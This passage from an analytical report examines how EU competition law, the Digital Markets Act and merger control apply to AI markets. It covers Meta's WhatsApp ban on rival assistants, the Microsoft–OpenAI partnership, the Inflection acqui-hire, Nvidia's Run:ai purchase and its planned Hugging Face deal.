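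The EU's Court of Justice rejected it on 25 February 2025. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) does not require access to be indispensable if the dominant company developed its platform for third parties to use as well as itself. Access need only make the other company's app more attractive to consumers. The authority must still show that the refusal could hinder competition, but not that it drove competitors out of the market. The dominant company can refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must provide access within a reasonable time, and it may ask for appropriate payment.

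Under *Bronner* Meta would probably win, because people can reach ChatGPT through its own app or website. The Commission has a much easier task under *Android Auto* because, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues, Meta plainly built WhatsApp's interface for other companies. The Commission therefore described the interface as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties".

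Meta can answer that it built the interface for shops and airlines to serve their customers, not for rival assistants. *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Court left open how to treat a platform that is open for some uses and reserved for others. The facts favour the Commission, since Meta's terms placed no limit on AI assistants before October 2025 and millions of people were using them. The law firm Steptoe also points out that withdrawing access is easier to condemn than refusing it in the first place. Yet Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with *Android Auto* unless the interface falls outside that judgment.

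The judgment also strengthens one of the examples in the brief, which Kowalski and colleagues wrote five months earlier. Cloud companies build data centres largely to rent them out, so a dominant one that refused to serve a competing AI developer could hardly rely on *Bronner*. But AI chips are often scarce, and Vandenborre and colleagues note that the Court did not settle what a company must do when it lacks the capacity to serve everyone.

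### Meta's objections and appeal

Meta denies that the interface is a key distribution channel for chatbots. Its argument is more convincing for ChatGPT, which is well known and has its own app, than for the smaller assistants Ribera mentioned, such as Luzia and Poke. Whether Meta is right would not settle the case, because access does not have to be essential under *Android Auto*.

Meta's complaint about price is stronger. The company said in a statement that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Mediaprint argued similarly in 1998 that dominance did not oblige it to subsidise competitors, and the Court in *Android Auto* allowed the platform's owner to receive appropriate payment. Ribera replied to Meta that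 its fee was too high for any competitor to sustain, but Chan notes that she gave no details. Free access is easier to defend as a temporary return to Meta's earlier terms than as a permanent rule.

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission had rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee restored meaningful access.

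Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, but a judge can suspend it on request. According to Steptoe, the court suspended the Commission's 2001 interim order against the data company IMS Health within months, because the Commission's legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable. The Commission later withdrew that order.

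### Two routes into the Digital Markets Act

The DMA can reach generative AI if an AI company itself qualifies as a gatekeeper or if a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service. The Commission has also used gatekeepers' existing obligations to open access for rival AI services. On 16 July 2026 it specified how Google must comply with two of these obligations, as described in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). From July 2027, Android users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, as they can wake Google's, and let it carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a taxi. From January 2027, Google must also share anonymised search data with competing search engines, and chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive it. The measures are binding, but they are not a finding that Google broke the rules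 and carry no fine.

The decision on search data could also make it easier for the Commission to designate independent AI companies as gatekeepers. If a chatbot with search functions counts as a search engine when its developer asks for Google's data, the developer may find it hard to deny that it runs a search engine when the Commission looks for new gatekeepers.

Cloud computing is already a core platform service, so the Commission can designate a cloud company as a gatekeeper without a change in the law. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should have gatekeeper duties.

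Kowalski and colleagues admit that the DMA will not cover every concern. It applies only to designated companies, and only to conduct that falls under its fixed list of duties. Meta is a gatekeeper for WhatsApp, for example, but Steptoe explains that none of the duties fitted the ban, since the closest one requires Meta to open WhatsApp to rival messaging services, not to AI assistants. The Commission therefore had to use Article 102.

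### Should generative AI be on the list?

The argument for making generative AI a core platform service is that large independent developers would have duties in advance, and the Commission would not have to define a market and prove dominance while competitors were losing customers. In the consultation on virtual worlds, several contributors similarly asked for a wider DMA and lower thresholds.

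Others told DG Competition that the EU already had the right tools for virtual worlds, and the events of 2026 lend some support to the same view about AI. The Commission applied Google's existing duties to AI assistants, and it stopped Meta's ban, at least formally, within months. A list of gatekeepers could also become outdated quickly, because the OECD found that the best model at a given price usually keeps that position for only a few months.

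Listing generative AI would probably not have helped the assistants that Meta shut out. They needed access to WhatsApp, which the Commission had already designated, but that designation did not require Meta to admit them. A new obligation on messaging services to admit AI assistants would have addressed this directly. Listing makes more sense where a developer's own model becomes the gateway through which other businesses reach their customers.

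## When a partnership or a mass hiring counts as a merger

Merger control applies to changes in who controls a company, while the rules on abuse apply to a company's conduct. The Commission must first determine whether a deal is a concentration and whether it has the power to review the deal. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection in 2024, the Commission found that the deal was a concentration but lacked the power to review it.

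### What a concentration is

Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually called the Merger Regulation, defines a concentration as a lasting change of control. This happens when two independent companies merge or when one gains control of all or part of another. Control means the possibility of exercising "decisive influence". A company can gain control by buying shares or assets, by contract or by any other means, so a deal without a share purchase can still be a concentration.

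The Commission's power to review a concentration normally depends on turnover. The main test in Article 1, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711* reproduces it, has two conditions:

- the companies have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion;
- at least two of them each have a turnover of more than €250 million in the EU.

Legalblog.ie's *Mergers & Concentrations [EU]* sets out an alternative test for smaller deals that affect several countries:

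- the companies have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €2.5 billion;
- at least two of them each have more than €100 million in the EU;
- in each of at least three member states, their combined turnover is more than €100 million and at least two of them each have more than €25 million.

Neither test covers a deal if every company involved earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. Both tests require two companies with substantial European sales, so they often don't cover the purchase of a start-up.

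### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by early 2025. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without telling Microsoft beforehand. OpenAI reappointed Altman four days later, and Microsoft briefly had the right to a non-voting observer on the board. Kowalski and colleagues report a preliminary conclusion that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI even after these events, but they do not give the reasoning.

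The British CMA's decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), is much more informative, although it applies a different test. UK law recognises three levels of influence over a company (material influence, de facto control and full legal control), and a move from one level to a higher one can count as a merger. The CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft accepted, but not de facto control. Microsoft could not appoint a director, its votes covered little more than an investor's usual protections, and OpenAI decided which models to develop. But Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property and had long been its only supplier of computing power.

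The result may have been close. The CMA wrote that there was no "bright line" between the two levels, and it gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's computing power. In January 2025, 13 months into the investigation, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over most new capacity in return for a right of first refusal. It was also too late for the CMA to review the material influence Microsoft gained in 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. Partnerships are hard for merger control to catch because influence can grow in steps that each look minor at the time. EU law is narrower than UK law because it does not treat influence that falls short of decisive as a concentration.

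The two companies have since loosened their ties further. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, and that it had given up the right of first refusal. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence, which runs until 2032, was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft remains a major shareholder and OpenAI's main cloud supplier, but a finding of control looks less likely than it did in 2024.

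### The case for and against partnerships

A partnership that is not a concentration can still help or harm competition. At the Commission's June 2024 workshop, the panel on generative AI agreed that partnerships should be seen as good for competition because they give start-ups inputs they need. According to Vandenborre, the panellists also warned that too much enforcement could discourage large firms from making such deals. Google's and Mistral AI's lawyers agreed on this, but their agreement is weaker evidence here than it was on which inputs matter, because large firms and start-ups both benefit from making these deals without intervention.

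Kowalski and colleagues list three possible gains from partnerships. The partners may combine skills and assets to make a product that would not otherwise exist. They may spread expertise across the market, which can lead to more innovation. They may also reduce costs or dependence when an input is scarce.

Microsoft and OpenAI clearly achieved the first of these gains, since Microsoft had the computing power and OpenAI had the models. It is harder to argue that they spread expertise while Microsoft held an exclusive licence. As for scarcity, the partnership gave OpenAI a great deal of computing power but also tied it to one supplier. OpenAI needed waivers from Microsoft before it could build more capacity elsewhere.

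The argument against partnerships is that they concentrate key inputs and create dependence. The CMA worried that Microsoft could restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which would hurt competing cloud providers and makers of office software. Benoît Cœuré of the French competition authority told the workshop that such deals were to be expected in a developing sector, but that some could weaken competition or lock companies in.

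Under Article 101, a restriction such as exclusivity has to be indispensable to qualify for an exemption. Exclusivity may well have been necessary in 2019, when Microsoft was risking $1 billion on a company with little to sell. But Microsoft and OpenAI kept working together after they ended the exclusive licence, which suggests that they no longer needed it by 2026.

### Microsoft hires Inflection's staff

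Inflection developed a foundation model and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's three founders. It also offered jobs to most of the staff and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. This is an acqui-hire, in which a company hires all or almost all of another company's key staff instead of buying it.

The Commission decided that the deal was a concentration. It explained that Microsoft had obtained all it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for foundation models and chatbots (statement reprinted in IEU Monitoring, 2024). Inflection had also announced that it would shift its business to an "AI studio" for companies. The Commission therefore saw a structural change in the market, even though Inflection survived as a company and kept its technology.

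This conclusion holds even though the licence was non-exclusive and left Inflection free to go on using its own model, because a model soon becomes obsolete if nobody develops it. The British CMA made this point when it examined the same deal in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, and concluded that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could be enough for a merger, even without other assets.

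Microsoft disagreed. According to the law firm Noerr, it told the CMA that the employees had not been transferred, because they had made their own choice. This argument has some merit. A company cannot sell its engineers, and reviewing ordinary recruitment as a merger would make it harder for them to change jobs. But Microsoft also got a licence to Inflection's technology, which ordinary recruitment does not provide, and Inflection had reportedly waived its legal rights over the hiring.

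It is less clear whether a deal counts as a merger when a company hires fewer people. Nvidia licensed technology from the chip company Groq and hired its top executives in a $20 billion deal. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. Under the Commission's reasoning on Inflection, an authority would have to ask whether Groq's market position moved to Nvidia along with the executives and the licence.

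### The Illumina judgment

Inflection's turnover was too low for the EU thresholds, so the Commission needed another way to review the deal. Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets a member state ask the Commission to examine a concentration below the thresholds if it affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in that state. In July 2024 the Commission invited member states to refer the Inflection deal, and seven did.

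The Commission had been encouraging such requests since 2021, even from states that could not review the deal themselves. It had used this approach to examine gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the Commission's decisions to take on that case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) states that the Commission may not encourage or accept a referral from a national authority that lacks the power to examine the deal under its own law. The law firm Weil explains that the Court was concerned about legal certainty, since companies must be able to find out "easily and quickly" which authority to notify.

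None of the seven states could review the Inflection deal under national law, so all of them withdrew their requests. The Commission announced the withdrawals on 18 September, a day before its deadline for deciding on the requests, and took no decision. The policy brief therefore had no legal effect on Microsoft when it called the deal a concentration the next day.

Two national authorities did reach decisions. The CMA had jurisdiction over the deal between Microsoft and Inflection because the two companies together had more than 25% of chatbot website visits in the UK, although Inflection added at most 5 percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because it considered Microsoft able to influence OpenAI. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024).

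Germany can review a deal based on its price. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) reports that the hiring and related contracts amounted to a takeover worth more than the €400 million threshold. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few users there. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in November 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* notes that until recently the Bundeskartellamt had not thought merger control could cover direct hiring. The Commission and the two national authorities agreed that the deal was a kind of merger, but only the CMA assessed its effect on competition.

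### Killer acquisitions

Authorities care about start-ups with few sales because of the risk of "killer acquisitions". Foo of Reuters explains that in these deals a big company buys a start-up to shut it down. In a reverse killer acquisition, the buyer gives up its own competing project and relies on the start-up's product. Customers lose a future alternative in both cases.

Such a case is hard to prove because the authority has to predict what the start-up would have become. The Dutch authority, the ACM, was among those that had asked the Commission to examine Inflection. It said in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time and that Microsoft might have removed an innovative newcomer. The CMA, however, found that Inflection had a very small share of chatbot visits and could not sustain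 its user numbers. Pi's main distinction was its emotional intelligence, but rivals did not see this as a serious threat and could readily copy many of the features Inflection was developing. None of the potential business customers who had considered Inflection's model thought it had an advantage over more established ones. The CMA's view is more convincing because the CMA had seen internal documents and evidence from competitors, while the ACM was asking for an investigation that never took place.

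The Dutch authority's wider complaint is that it could not have examined the deal, however promising Inflection's chatbot Pi had been. It asked for a "call-in power" to review selected deals below its thresholds.

### Italy, Nvidia and Run:ai

Italy already had such a power, and used it in 2024 when Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, for $700 million. Run:ai's software schedules and distributes work across many AI chips. Its revenue was negligible, but the Italian authority may review a deal below its thresholds if it finds concrete risks to competition and the deal meets certain other conditions. The authority called in the deal and referred it to the Commission on 30 September, less than four weeks after the Illumina judgment. The Commission accepted the referral a month later.

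The Commission cleared Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai without conditions on 20 December 2024. According to EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*, the Commission thought Nvidia was probably dominant in graphics processors for data centres. It examined whether Nvidia could make its chips work badly with competing software, or Run:ai's software work badly with competing chips. It found that widely used tools kept Nvidia's chips compatible with rival software, as Run:ai's competitors confirmed, and that customers had good alternatives to Run:ai.

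ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression organisation, had raised the separate concern that Run:ai's software could significantly improve the performance of Nvidia's chips, which already led the market. ARTICLE 19's *European Commission* criticises the clearance because the deal would reinforce Nvidia's dominance. That may be true, but customers gain when chips do more work for the same money. The concern would be more serious if Nvidia kept the improvement from working on rival chips, and the Commission did examine that possibility.

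Nvidia sued the Commission in January 2025 even though the Commission had approved its deal. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025), Nvidia argues that the Commission misread Article 22 and the Illumina judgment, because Italy's call-in powers are "loosely defined", discretionary and applied after the event. It also argues that Italy made its request too late. Article 22 gives a member state 15 working days to make a request, counted from the notification of the deal or, if no notification is required, from when the deal becomes known to that state.

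The Commission argues that Italian law gave the authority power over the deal, as Illumina requires. Ribera has also defended referrals as a way to keep checking potentially problematic deals. The wording of the judgment favours the Commission, but the Court's reasoning about legal certainty gives Nvidia a serious argument. A company that can calculate its turnover before it signs a contract still cannot predict whether an authority will call in the deal.

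The General Court heard the case in March 2026 and has not yet ruled. MLex's *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told* reports that Nvidia accused the Commission of trying again to expand its powers. *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* (Boyce, 2026) reports that the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's decision in the national courts. The question may mean that they see the call-in as valid unless an Italian court annuls it, but judges' questions are a poor guide to their verdict.

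The outcome of Nvidia's case will not change the Run:ai deal, but it matters for other companies' deals. Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, reports that nine member states had call-in powers by June 2026 and another 12 were due to get them. Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority said that without referrals, several authorities would review the same deal at different times. Gray also said that, apart from Italy, nearly every country with the power had used it only once. If Nvidia won only on its timing argument, call-in referrals could continue, with stricter attention to the deadline.

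The outcome also affects the Digital Markets Act. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned concentrations in the digital sector, even those below every threshold, and the Commission passes the information to member states. JD Supra's *Illumina/Grail* explains that this duty, combined with Article 22, would have given the Commission access to any gatekeeper's deal, but that after Illumina that access depends on member states with their own powers over deals below the thresholds. The duty also covers only concentrations, so a gatekeeper that regards a mass hiring as ordinary recruitment may not report it.

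### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models and data. The price of $12.9 billion (€11.1 billion) makes it Nvidia's second-biggest deal, according to Euronews' *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

A full takeover is plainly a concentration, but it is unclear who may review it. If Hugging Face has an EU turnover of €100 million or less, the deal falls below both EU tests. Germany's threshold may then be the most useful, because the price is almost 28 times the required €400 million. Hugging Face would need substantial operations in Germany, a condition that should be easier to meet than it was for Pi because millions of developers use the platform. Germany could also refer the deal to the Commission. Nvidia's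 complaint about discretionary powers would have much less force against a German review, since the law fixes the threshold in advance.

Stan reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia could, for example, feature models that run best on its own chips more prominently. The purchase threatens competition more directly than the Run:ai deal did, because developers go to Hugging Face to find models and rival chip makers need those models to run well on their products.

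Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open. It has a commercial reason to, because a wide choice of free models increases demand for chips. But an open platform can still favour some models in its search results, or support one maker's chips better than another's. A public promise is also weaker than a formal commitment, which the Commission can make a condition of approval if it has the power to review the deal.
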